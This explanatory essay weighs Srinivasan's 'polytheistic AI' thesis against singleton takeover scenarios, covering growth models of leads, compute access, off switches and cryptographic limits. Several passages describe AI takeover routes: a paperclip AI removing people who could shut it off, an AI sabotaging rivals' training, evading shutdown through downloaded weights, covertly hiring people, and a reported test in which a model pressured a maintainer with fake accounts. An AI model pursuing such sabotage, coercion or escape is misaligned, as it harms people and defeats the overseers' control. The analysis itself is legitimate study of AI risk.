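# Balaji Srinivasan's thesis that AI will be "polytheistic, not monotheistic"

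## What Srinivasan claims and where the thesis came from

Balaji Srinivasan uses "polytheistic AI" to describe a future in which many strong AI systems, belonging to different states, companies and communities, balance one another. He contrasts it with "monotheistic AI", the expectation that one all-powerful system will dominate. Researchers usually use the term "multipolar" for a world in which several AIs or their owners hold comparable power.

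Srinivasan is an American entrepreneur and investor. He co-founded the genetic-testing company Counsyl, was chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and was a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He also wrote *The Network State* (2022), which argues that online communities can raise money, acquire land and eventually win recognition as countries.

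### The picture he opposes

Srinivasan rejects the view that AI will lead to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a singleton, a single agent with decisive control over the world. The usual argument for expecting one starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AI research is intellectual work, so an AGI could help design its successor, which would do the research faster still. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. If it runs fast enough, a laboratory's lead of a few months could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals combined.

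Those steps don't guarantee that the winning system will have a goal its makers would endorse. Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips. A powerful enough version would have reason to get rid of people even if it didn't hate them, because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain atoms it could use.

Beren (2026) judged in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that until recently most discussion of AI had assumed a singleton, openly or by default. One example it gives is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the leading American system either takes over the world or joins forces with its Chinese rival.

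### From the X posts to the essay

Srinivasan argued against this view in two posts on X on 19 and 21 November 2023. OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and religious explanations were circulating. Farrell (2023), in *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, remarked that the reporting seemed to attribute Altman's dismissal to God rather than sex.

A reader of Tomas Pueyo's newsletter, Uncharted Territories, summarised the two posts in a comment. According to the comment, Srinivasan argued that the existence of China alone means at least two AGIs, and that friction in the physical world would stop the first superintelligence from taking over before others could counterbalance it. He expected that private keys, the secret numbers needed to use a locked device or sign a transaction, would protect almost everything by then. He also thought the best route to safe AI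 was for several open-source AGIs to compete and cooperate. Pueyo already used the phrase "the polytheistic argument" in his reply, but he was unconvinced about the friction because an AI could hire people and order goods online.

Srinivasan gave the fullest statement of his thesis three weeks later, when he talked for more than two hours with the podcast host Nathan Labenz. In Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, he dates his remarks to 11 December 2023 because the field moves so fast. He considered machine intelligence plausible, pointing out that flight evolved separately in birds, bats and bees, so intelligence could arise in silicon as well as in carbon. But he objected to the idea that there would be a single winner and to the idea that it could do without people.

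He returned to the theme on 28 July 2025 with Martin Casado and Erik Torenberg, two partners at his old firm. Early in a16z's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2025), the three discuss monotheistic and polytheistic AGI as competing paradigms. Srinivasan then published *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, probably at the very end of July or in early August. The essay is undated, but it links to the July episode, and Bored Reading, a site that collects blog posts, listed it as three weeks old when another blogger's review of July 2025 was one week old.

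In 2023 Srinivasan mostly based his prediction of rival AIs on the rivalry between governments. In the essay he says rival AIs already exist, writing that "we empirically observe polytheistic AI", with many models from many factions at similar levels of ability. From this he predicts a balance of power between "human/AI fusions", a phrase that reflects his view of AI as amplified intelligence, a tool that strengthens the person who directs it. Most of the essay's other points concern what AI cannot do, or cannot do alone. Srinivasan sums them up as "constrained AI rather than omnipotent AI" and concedes that someone may yet overcome the constraints.

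Fortune (2025) reported on 11 August that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had adopted Srinivasan's description of AI as "middle-to-middle", meaning that people still have to write the instructions at the start and check the results at the end. Srinivasan returned to that argument in April 2026 in a16z's *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026). Two weeks later, in a16z's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2026), he returned to the role of cryptography in a world full of AI fakes. Neither episode's description contains the word "polytheism", so it is unclear whether he still puts the whole thesis in those terms.

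### Vengeful gods and their priests

Srinivasan told Labenz that writing about AI risk is "extremely Abrahamic", meaning that it follows the pattern of Judaism, Christianity and Islam. He sees the story of a vengeful AI that turns everyone into paperclips as a modern version of the one in Genesis, where Lot's wife becomes a pillar of salt when she looks back at the destruction of Sodom. He thinks that people from a culture with one God imagine one AI without noticing, and that Indians, whose polytheism never died out, find it more natural to expect many. He agrees with them and predicts that every group will have its own AI god and that there will be a "war of the gods".

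Srinivasan imagines an AI god that appears as Jesus, George Washington, or Lee Kuan Yew, the founding prime minister of Singapore. It speaks the visitor's language and knows the history of the visitor's culture, and people consult it for guidance as they would an oracle. He expects engineers to serve such AIs the way priests serve a Hindu temple, both believing in the god and keeping the place running, down to pouring the ghee for the fires. The comparison depends on a factual claim, that an AI cannot keep working without people to maintain it, and one can accept or reject that claim without any view about religion.

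The comparison is a weak argument against the singleton. It is a guess about why some people find the idea natural, and a belief can have a cultural origin and still be true. The case for a singleton rests on how quickly AI might speed up AI research, which is unrelated to anyone's upbringing. Srinivasan also added the vengeance, since Bostrom's paperclip maker isn't motivated by revenge. And pantheons are not a very reassuring model of balance, since the Greek gods' war with the Titans ended with Zeus as ruler.

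### Who the gods are

In the conversation with Labenz, Srinivasan said that American dominance had lasted from about 1991 to 2021 and that a "tripolar" world would replace it. He labels the three poles NYT, CCP and BTC, after *The New York Times*, the Chinese Communist Party and Bitcoin. They stand for American technology under American rules, Chinese technology under Chinese rules, and a global, decentralised technology that bows to neither capital. (He insisted on "tripolar" as opposed to "multipolar", but in the researchers' sense of the word three poles are enough.)

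Srinivasan sees central command as China's advantage. For two or three decades, its government has ensured that every important American product has a Chinese version under state control, and he sees no reason why AI should be different. The state can also draw on huge, clean datasets from apps such as WeChat, and it can pay citizens small sums in digital yuan to produce more data. He adds that China deploys machines in the physical world much faster than America because it has fewer regulations and local objections.

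Developers at the decentralised pole would gain by ignoring rules. They could train on every film, song and book regardless of copyright, much as the first Hollywood studios moved to California to escape Thomas Edison's patents. Their money would come from cryptocurrency. Srinivasan estimated that if Bitcoin reached a few hundred thousand dollars, between a third and a half of the world's billionaires would owe their fortunes to crypto. He calls this pole, the closest to his own career, a freedom movement.

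Srinivasan places India mostly in this third group. He does not expect it to compete for first or second, but he expects many of the founders who want to answer to neither Washington nor Beijing to be Indian or Israeli. India built a large drug industry by declining to honour Western patents, and he hopes it will do the same with "generic AI" by letting firms train on copyrighted work and leaving the owners to sue in Indian courts. Elsewhere in the conversation he gives India an AI god of its own, so his count of three is approximate.

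The scheme is looser in America, where he expects AI to split along party lines. He classes OpenAI and Google DeepMind as "blue AI", tied to the institutions of Democratic America, and thinks Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, may become "red AI". He places Apple partly in the Chinese pole because it manufactures in China, and the crypto exchange Binance between the Chinese and decentralised poles.

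Srinivasan describes AI in terms of owners and jurisdictions. This gives good reason to think that more than one group will want an AI under its own control, but much less reason to think that their AIs will be equally strong. Labenz also objected that the whole analysis seems to assume AI stays a fairly ordinary technology. He said AI safety researchers would consider a world where film studios sue Indian AI firms in Indian courts a normal one, not the one that worries them most. Srinivasan answered with a series of mathematical and physical limits on what any AI could do, so his geopolitical argument depends on those limits holding.

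### The case against Washington

Srinivasan's thesis draws heavily on his politics. He believes that the US government is failing, that it cares about controlling AI and not about safety, and that it could not bind the rest of the world anyway. His immediate target was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. He saw the order as the beginning of a "software FDA", a reference to the American drug regulator. He compared it to the first income-tax form, which was simple and applied only to the very rich.

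On motive, he points to the government's record. He cites the disputed allegation that Washington funded the creation of the Covid virus in Wuhan, which he considers credible, and accuses Washington of risking nuclear war with Russia over Ukraine. He says nobody faced consequences for either. He uses nuclear technology as his example of what safety regulation leads to, saying the country kept the bombs and gave up most of the cheap energy. He says people who still look to Washington for protection have "replaced GOD with GOV".

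Srinivasan doubts that the US government has the capacity to regulate AI, citing interest on the federal debt, which he says has overtaken defence spending. He compares asking it to regulate AI to asking the Soviet Union in 1989 to regulate the internet. He argues that a policy applies only where "guys with guns" can enforce it, so he expects American regulators to stifle AI at home while China, India and decentralised developers continue to build it.

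These are opinions, and at least one of them is out of date, because President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before it could grow into the agency that Srinivasan predicted. His two complaints are also largely separate, since American rules would stop at the border even if the government's motives were good. The point about enforcement is stronger, and it is a large part of why some advocates of regulation want international agreements. But it conflicts somewhat with the rest of the thesis, because if American regulators did stifle American developers, one of the three poles would weaken and the balance of power that Srinivasan expects would become less even.

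### Four claims in one

Srinivasan tends to treat four separate claims as one. He holds that many AIs of comparable strength exist now, that this will last, that each has limits that keep it dependent on people, and that many AIs are safer than one. In the essay, he infers a future balance of power from the present state of the market, linking the two only with the word "so". Someone could accept any one of the four claims and doubt the other three, and the evidence for each is different.

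Testing the best models shows how far apart today's AIs are, but it can't show that any parity will last. Under the argument for a singleton, the race can stay close until AI does most of the research, and then the leader pulls away. The relevant evidence is whether small leads grow or shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

The limits on each AI matter whether or not it has rivals. If no AI can act without human help or get past a cryptographic lock, even a lone AI would be much less dangerous than Bostrom's paperclip maker. Having more AIs does not restore those limits if AIs can do these things. This part of the thesis has to be supported by facts about robots, cryptography and how AI systems behave when they run with little supervision.

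The claim about safety would need its own argument even if the other three were secure. Evenly matched AIs could still fight one another or put dangerous weapons within everyone's reach. Much depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given technology makes it easier to attack or to protect. People could also lose control without there being a single winner. Labenz, who credited the idea to the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, described a gradual process, over perhaps ten years or a hundred, in which AI systems take over more and more of production until it no longer requires people. Srinivasan said he expected something like this, at least in the form of massive economic disruption, and counted it as part of the normal world.

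## Why there might be many AIs of similar strength

Srinivasan bases his forecast of a balance of power on how close the many rival models were in strength in mid-2025. He also calls AI "empirically decentralizing" because there are so many AI companies, the new tools let a small team do much more, and developers keep releasing good open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

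In August 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser, took up the argument on X. He wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" and quoted in full Srinivasan's prediction of a balance of power. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces the post. Sacks added that the leading models scored about the same on benchmarks and were becoming specialised, and that their makers kept leapfrogging one another. He thought such leapfrogging should be impossible once a rapid take-off has begun. He counted five American companies at the frontier and hoped their rivalry would prevent what he considered the likeliest dystopia, in which corporate and state power combine.

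Sacks allowed that the race could change. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* supports this with the example of Google, which entered search late and took over a market that had seemed settled. But the example also suggests that the AI race could end with one dominant company, as search did.

The way laboratories keep overtaking one another is decent evidence that none had started a fast loop of self-improvement by August 2025, but it is weak evidence about what comes later, because a race that ends with one dominant AI would also look close until AI did most of the research.

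### What happens to a lead

A simple growth model shows what would have to be true for a small lead to become a large one. Let C be the ability of a developer's best AI, and suppose that it grows according to

dC/dt = kC^p

Here k sets the overall speed, and p describes how much an AI's capability helps it improve further. Dividing both sides by C gives the percentage growth rate, kC^(p−1). If p equals 1, leader and follower grow by the same percentage, so the ratio of their capabilities stays constant. If p is below 1, the follower grows by a larger percentage, and the ratio shrinks towards 1. If p is above 1, the leader grows by a larger percentage, and the ratio grows without limit.

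Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If p is 1, the ratio of their abilities depends only on how often ability doubles. If it doubles once a year, the leader has 1.19 times the follower's ability. If it doubles every quarter, the leader has twice the follower's ability. If it doubles every week, the leader has about 8,000 times the follower's ability, because three months allow 13 doublings.

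If p is 2, ability would become infinite on a definite date. The same three-month lead makes the leader 1.25 times as able as the follower when the leader is a year from that date, 4 times as able when it is a month away, and 14 times as able when it is a week away. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must break down at some point, but a lead could seem unimportant for years and become decisive within weeks. If p is one half and both developers start from almost nothing, the leader is 1.78 times as able as the follower after one year and only 1.05 times as able after ten.

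In each of these cases, the follower reaches every level exactly three months after the leader. Most people measure the race by the gap in months, but that gap can remain steady while the ratio between leader and follower shrinks, stays the same or grows very rapidly.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described the same kinds of growth in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, and added a worse one. He said someone might make a sudden leap, such as discovering nanotechnology or a way to multiply computing power by a hundred. They could immediately use it to find the other possible improvements before anyone else, and then take over everything. Because so much is unknown, he doubted that the competitors would "roughly stay within sight of each other".

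Nobody has measured p for AI that improves itself, but there is some reason to think it is below 1. Developers have to multiply the resources they put into training for each equal reduction in a language model's error, and they have needed rapidly growing budgets and research staffs to keep making progress. Chips, power stations and data centres also take months or years to build, no matter how capable the AI ordering them is. But this evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research, so it may be a poor guide to what happens once AI does most of it.

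### From a lead to control

Even in a fast loop of self-improvement, each round takes time, so the advantage from a lead depends on how many rounds fit into it. If a laboratory takes three months to train each successor, a three-month lead amounts to one generation, and the follower finishes its own version while the leader trains the next. Present training schedules are only a rough guide, because a laboratory can improve the software around a model much faster than it can train a new one, and a future AI might learn continuously without being retrained.

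The leader must then turn its intelligence into power before its rivals catch up. Winning power through elections could take years, and earning enough money to buy up the world's chips would probably also take longer than a few months. Sabotage would be quicker. An AI could break into a rival's computers and delete the rival's model, or plant small errors that spoiled its training without being noticed. A close race makes sabotage more tempting but also harder, because the rival would have its own AI on guard, only slightly weaker than the attacker.

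The followers can also combine. In the strategy game *Civilization*, large empires grow faster than small ones, but in multiplayer games players often ally against whoever is in front. Using the worked figures as a rough guide for AI, a leader 1.19 times as capable as each of its rivals could be outmatched by any two of them if their abilities add together even partly, while a leader 8,000 times as capable would have little to fear from any realistic alliance. The followers also have to notice the lead in time, which is difficult if the leader keeps its best system secret.

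In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin warned that a balance among AIs may be unstable, drawing on his experience of trying to keep Ethereum decentralised. The objection is awkward for Srinivasan because it comes from the crypto world, which he offers as a model. In Ethereum, people could see power concentrating and push against it. If AIs become much stronger than people, only other AIs, or people using them, could push back, so a stable balance would depend on them forming a coalition to do so.

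### How close the race is

The leading companies' models were nearly equal in strength in October 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Google had not been so close to the top since February. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, equates 8 points on this index with about four months of progress in early 2026. At that rate, Google's three-point gap represents about six weeks of progress.

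Open-weight models are further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of the best ones from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because the model's score didn't change. Raschka found lags of roughly two to six months for several major releases since 2024, with no steady trend. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, while Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

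*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points in October, ahead of two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which both had 53. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. The longer history also supports Srinivasan's thesis. In a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which set the best result of each period at 100, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

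Open models do worse on other tests. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, compared models on cybersecurity, the skill an AI would need to sabotage a rival. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap of four to seven months, though it tested slightly older open models. The gap it found had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

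How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. This is likely because developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, or because the answers leak into its training data. If so, lags as short as Kimi's probably make open models look closer than they are in general use.

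All these comparisons also leave out models that the public can't use. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was a limited version of a more advanced model, Mythos 5, and that the company had tightly restricted access to Mythos 5 because of its hacking ability. The race to a singleton would be between the best models inside the laboratories, so figures for released models may not show how far ahead the leader is.

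How much of the followers' progress depends on the leaders is also disputed. A developer can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. An April 2026 Epoch AI newsletter examined whether Chinese and open-weight developers could compete through distillation and talent. The growth model above assumes that each developer improves independently. With distillation, a follower would improve as the leader did, so the gap could stay small for years even if the follower could not advance as fast alone. The leader could then widen the gap by keeping its best model private. To the extent that today's parity comes from distillation, it is a poor basis for predicting a lasting balance of power.

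### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The growth model depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of this, how well AI models choose experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. They gave 20 models eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model specified experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, ran them on a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. They also had 24 human experts attempt the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two experts per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each.

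Claude Opus 5.5 was, by a rough estimate, 2.3 times as efficient as the human baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. On the recent trend, a laboratory three months ahead of a rival would get twice as much from an hour of experiments, compared with 1.16 times as much on the older trend.

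The model predicts an accelerating percentage growth rate when p is above 1, although more money and chips could produce it too. The acceleration disappears when Jaffe and Sherburn ignore computing time and measure only the quality of the final results from the same experiment. On that measure, the models' scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout. They also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, and much real research has neither.

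Jaffe and Sherburn then put their faster trend into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model. The model's probability that better research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that the new trend continues and applies to the laboratories' own research. The result is still a serious reason not to assume that the race will stay as close as it was in 2025. Even if rivals all adopted AI researchers within weeks of one another, the gap in ability between them could grow, because each week of delay would put a laboratory further behind than it does now.

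### Who has the chips and who gets access

Companies that can run the most experiments gain the most from making them more efficient. If an AI doubles the value of each chip-hour, a company with ten times the chips gains ten times as much useful computing. Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove this advantage. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. The company planned to publish the weights by the end of the month, which would let other organisations run K3 on their own machines, but Moonshot would still need its own chips to train the next model.

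Small teams have gained a great deal from AI, as Srinivasan says, but many of them rent it from a few American companies, and the US government showed in June 2026 that it can quickly interrupt their access. On 12 June, within days of Fable 5's wide release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

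Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. By 27 June the government was also deciding which companies could use Anthropic's new models, as Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*.

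The restrictions did not last long. The Commerce Department lifted its limits on Anthropic on 30 June after a security review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI's limits ended about a week later, but that a White House official insisted the company had never needed permission. But on 2 June President Trump had ordered agencies to build a lasting framework for vetting models before release, according to Fortune (2026). This framework is closer to the "software FDA" Srinivasan feared than anything in President Biden's order.

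The episode counts against Sacks's hope that several strong companies would keep corporate and state power apart, because two of the strongest gave in within a month. It fits Srinivasan's view of geopolitics better, since foreign governments that saw Washington switch off the best models have good reason to want their own.

Open weights are the best support for Srinivasan's claim that AI is decentralising. The US government can't recall a model that people abroad have already downloaded, and on the measurements above, anyone with enough chips can run one that is about three to ten months behind the best released model. The value of such a model again depends on the speed of progress. A model ten months behind has 56% of the leader's ability if ability doubles every year, but 10% if it doubles every quarter.

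## What is supposed to limit each AI: people, the physical world and cryptography

Srinivasan also makes an argument that does not depend on AIs being closely matched. He thinks every AI, including the leading one, needs people, faces friction in the physical world and cannot overcome certain mathematical limits.

### Prompting and checking

Today's AI works "middle-to-middle", so Srinivasan expects businesses to spend their money on the two ends, prompting and checking, as the work in between becomes cheap. Prompting includes typing in any context the AI can't sense. He thinks the need for checking makes AI more useful for images than for text or code, because a person can check a picture at a glance but has to read code line by line.

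He calls AI amplified intelligence because it depends on people. In the Cognitive Revolution conversation, he described it as the latest step in a long history of people relying on tools. In his account, fire did part of the work of digestion and clothes replaced fur, which left our ancestors more energy for growing brains. On this view, AI might give the world another 20 or 30 people as capable as Elon Musk, but it won't produce an artificial Musk.

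Labenz doubted that the person would stay necessary. Programmers could already give a language model a goal and run it in a loop, letting it plan, act, look at the result and plan again. In late 2023 these agents usually got stuck, but Labenz blamed the models' limited ability, not the design. He also described a Google DeepMind study of difficult medical cases in which the AI alone diagnosed better than doctors who used it. In chess, too, the best player was for a time a person with a computer, but now the person adds nothing. Srinivasan answered that somebody still types the prompt, and that a better-informed prompt gets a better answer.

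OpenAI's figures on its own research favour Labenz. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish a task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

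Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the figures don't show that an agent could decide what to research. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development. The figures are also relevant to what Srinivasan calls the economic constraint, which is that every call to a model costs money. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and some used as much as $23,000. Cost evidently restrains small users much more than it restrains the leading laboratories.

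The need for prompts may disappear sooner than the need for checking. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic methods, both found by its model Claude Mythos. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, by the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), notes that the staff seemed to have done little more than tell the model to find something and keep going. But Green calls verification the new bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that only look right. A program that recovers a secret key within hours is easy to check, but a paper argument for a small speed-up is hard to check, and even a proof that a computer can check may prove the wrong statement.

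This supports Srinivasan's view of how people will work with AI, but it is weaker evidence that AI will stay dependent on them. People check an AI's work to make sure it serves their purposes, whereas an AI with a goal of its own would only have to find out whether its plan was working. If it were breaking into a computer, it would know at once whether it had succeeded. Having a person direct the AI is also no safeguard if that person wants to dominate everyone else.

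### The off switch and the actuator

Srinivasan argues that AI is physically limited because it runs on chips, and people can cut the power or, in his example, pour water on them. An AI that spread through the internet like a virus would encounter only a few operating systems, so a handful of executives at Apple, Google and Microsoft could remove it by updating a billion devices. To survive without people, an AI would need robots to dig up ore, build generators and data centres, and defend them from attack. He thought this would take hundreds of millions of robots, all online and open to hijacking.

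He also conjectured that people could disable an AI with the right input. Researchers at FAR AI, a safety organisation, had found a strategy that beat a superhuman Go program, although any good human player would have seen through it. He reasoned that publishing a model's weights makes it safer if anyone who has them can search for such blind spots. But this wouldn't help against a model whose owner kept the weights secret, and attackers could use the same method against the AIs guarding everyone else.

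The off switch works best on a model that one company runs on its own machines, as Anthropic showed in June 2026 when it turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. It works badly on the decentralised AI that Srinivasan favours, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. He says Bitcoin is the closest thing to a system that nobody can turn off, and that it survives only because millions of people keep it going. But no single one of them can stop it. An AI that earned money for its users could likewise depend on many people without any one of them being able to turn it off.

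When Labenz described how things might go wrong, Srinivasan kept asking what the actuator was, meaning what would turn the AI's output into physical harm. He accepted only two answers, a drone or a person the AI had persuaded. He dismissed the persuaded person as a kind of cultist or terrorist that governments already know how to handle. Labenz replied that AI could displace people without attacking anyone. An engineered virus would be another actuator. Srinivasan trusted the human immune system to deal with that, which is odd because he also blamed a laboratory virus for killing millions.

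### Whether people would work for an AI

Srinivasan thinks people persuaded by an AI would serve it poorly because they have interests of their own. A hand does what its owner wants because it lives or dies with the body, but an employee obeys only up to a point. If each member of a group can win or lose, two people have four possible outcomes and n people have 2^n, and in many of these some members gain by betraying the rest. Start-ups reduce the problem by giving staff shares, so that everyone profits together. An AI with a thousand human followers would have to keep them all interested, while a thousand drones would obey even orders to destroy themselves.

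The arithmetic is right but proves little, because large companies face the same 2^n outcomes and get people to turn up by paying them. Tomas Pueyo replied that an AI could pay people too. It could open companies and bank accounts online, earn or steal money, hire remote workers and send blueprints to Chinese factories, which would ship back the finished goods. Later it could build its own factories and fill them with general-purpose robots. Pueyo thought this might take only months, and that the AI might eliminate its digital rivals in the meantime.

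None of these workers would have to worship the AI or even know they worked for one. The risk that people will defect protects them against an AI that asks for something plainly against their interests, but a harmful plan can consist of small jobs that each look harmless. An AI could also pressure people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes a July 2026 test in which a model used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

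Pueyo's timetable may be too short. George Hotz, whose company comma makes driver-assistance hardware, writes in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) that suppliers send the wrong part, components fail after 20 minutes and the boat from China takes three weeks. A chip takes three months to make, even though people are barely involved. These problems delay an AI but don't stop it. The delay could still help Srinivasan's thesis, because a rival three months behind would reach the leader's present level while the leader waited for one batch of chips. It would not slow down sabotage, which doesn't require a factory.

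Robots are improving too. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The same month, Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. This is still far from a workforce that could run a mine or repair a data centre without people, but software that can control a robot is arriving well before the hundreds of millions of robots Srinivasan thought an AI would need.

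Srinivasan's view of the physical limits seems to have shifted. In his essay, he calls drones a killer AI that already exists, and according to a16z's description of the April 2026 episode, he now thinks physical tasks are easier to automate than digital ones. His thesis therefore depends more on the mathematical limits.

### What chaos rules out

In the essay, Srinivasan says that AI "provably" can't solve chaotic, turbulent or cryptographic equations. A system is chaotic when tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, an error of one part in a million grows as large as the quantity being forecast in 20 days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. More intelligence doesn't slow this growth, so Srinivasan is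 right that a superintelligence couldn't think for a million years and then make one perfect move.

An agent rarely has to act that way, because it can check conditions every hour and correct its course, as a pilot flies through turbulence without predicting each gust. Srinivasan himself says one has to react to such systems in real time, and a fast AI should do that better than people. Chaos also makes forecasts less reliable for anyone trying to stop the AI.

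AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, the most famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution shows that it is risky to assume AI can't solve a problem just because people have failed to, though it doesn't make long forecasts of turbulence possible.

### How a signature works

Cryptography is the more serious limit. Srinivasan expects drones and robots to obey only the holder of the right private key, so no single AI could take them all over. He adds that an AI can fake a photograph but can't fake a digital signature or create extra bitcoin.

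A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. In a small example of RSA, one signature method, the key's owner picks two primes, 2 and 11, and publishes their product, 22, along with the number 3. The private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the owner raises it to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 22 and keeps the remainder, 16. Anyone can check this signature by raising 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 22. The remainder is 4, the original message, so the signature is genuine.

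The owner worked out the 7 from the two primes. Subtracting 1 from each prime and multiplying the results gives 10, and 7 works because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10. A forger who sees only 22 and 3 can find the key by splitting 22 into its primes. That is easy for 22, but nobody has published a practical way to do it on ordinary computers for the 617-digit products in common use.

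Guessing a Bitcoin private key doesn't work either, because there are about 10^77 possible keys. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second for the age of the universe would cover less than one part in 10^47 of them. A near miss also looks no different from any other wrong guess, so an AI has no pattern to learn from.

### Why "provably" is wrong

Nobody has proved that there is no quick way to compute the private key from the public key. Srinivasan was more careful in 2023, when he said that some of this would break down if someone proved that P equals NP, which means, roughly, that every puzzle with an easily checked answer is also easy to solve. Even a proof that P does not equal NP would not show that RSA is safe, because factoring could be easy while other such puzzles are hard.

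AI Frontiers outlines five possible worlds that the theorist Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995. Secure cryptography is impossible in three of them, though most experts doubt we live in one of those. In "Cryptomania", strangers can agree on a secret over a public channel, as web browsers appear to do today. In "Minicrypt", they can't, but signatures and cryptocurrencies still work. So most of Srinivasan's argument would still hold without public-key encryption, although many systems would have to change their signature scheme. NIST, the US standards agency, says adopting a new algorithm has usually taken 10 to 20 years.

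AI has already weakened one signature scheme, HAWK, which was a candidate for a future standard until Claude Mythos found an attack that roughly halved its bits of security, as Green explains. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so with a fall from 128 bits to 64, for example, an attack takes 18 billion billion times less work. Claude applied known tools more thoroughly and used no new mathematics. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and longer keys could repair it but would reduce the efficiency that was its main attraction. Green expects AI to make more progress against public-key methods, which depend on a few tidy mathematical structures, than against ordinary ciphers, which their designers make messy on purpose.

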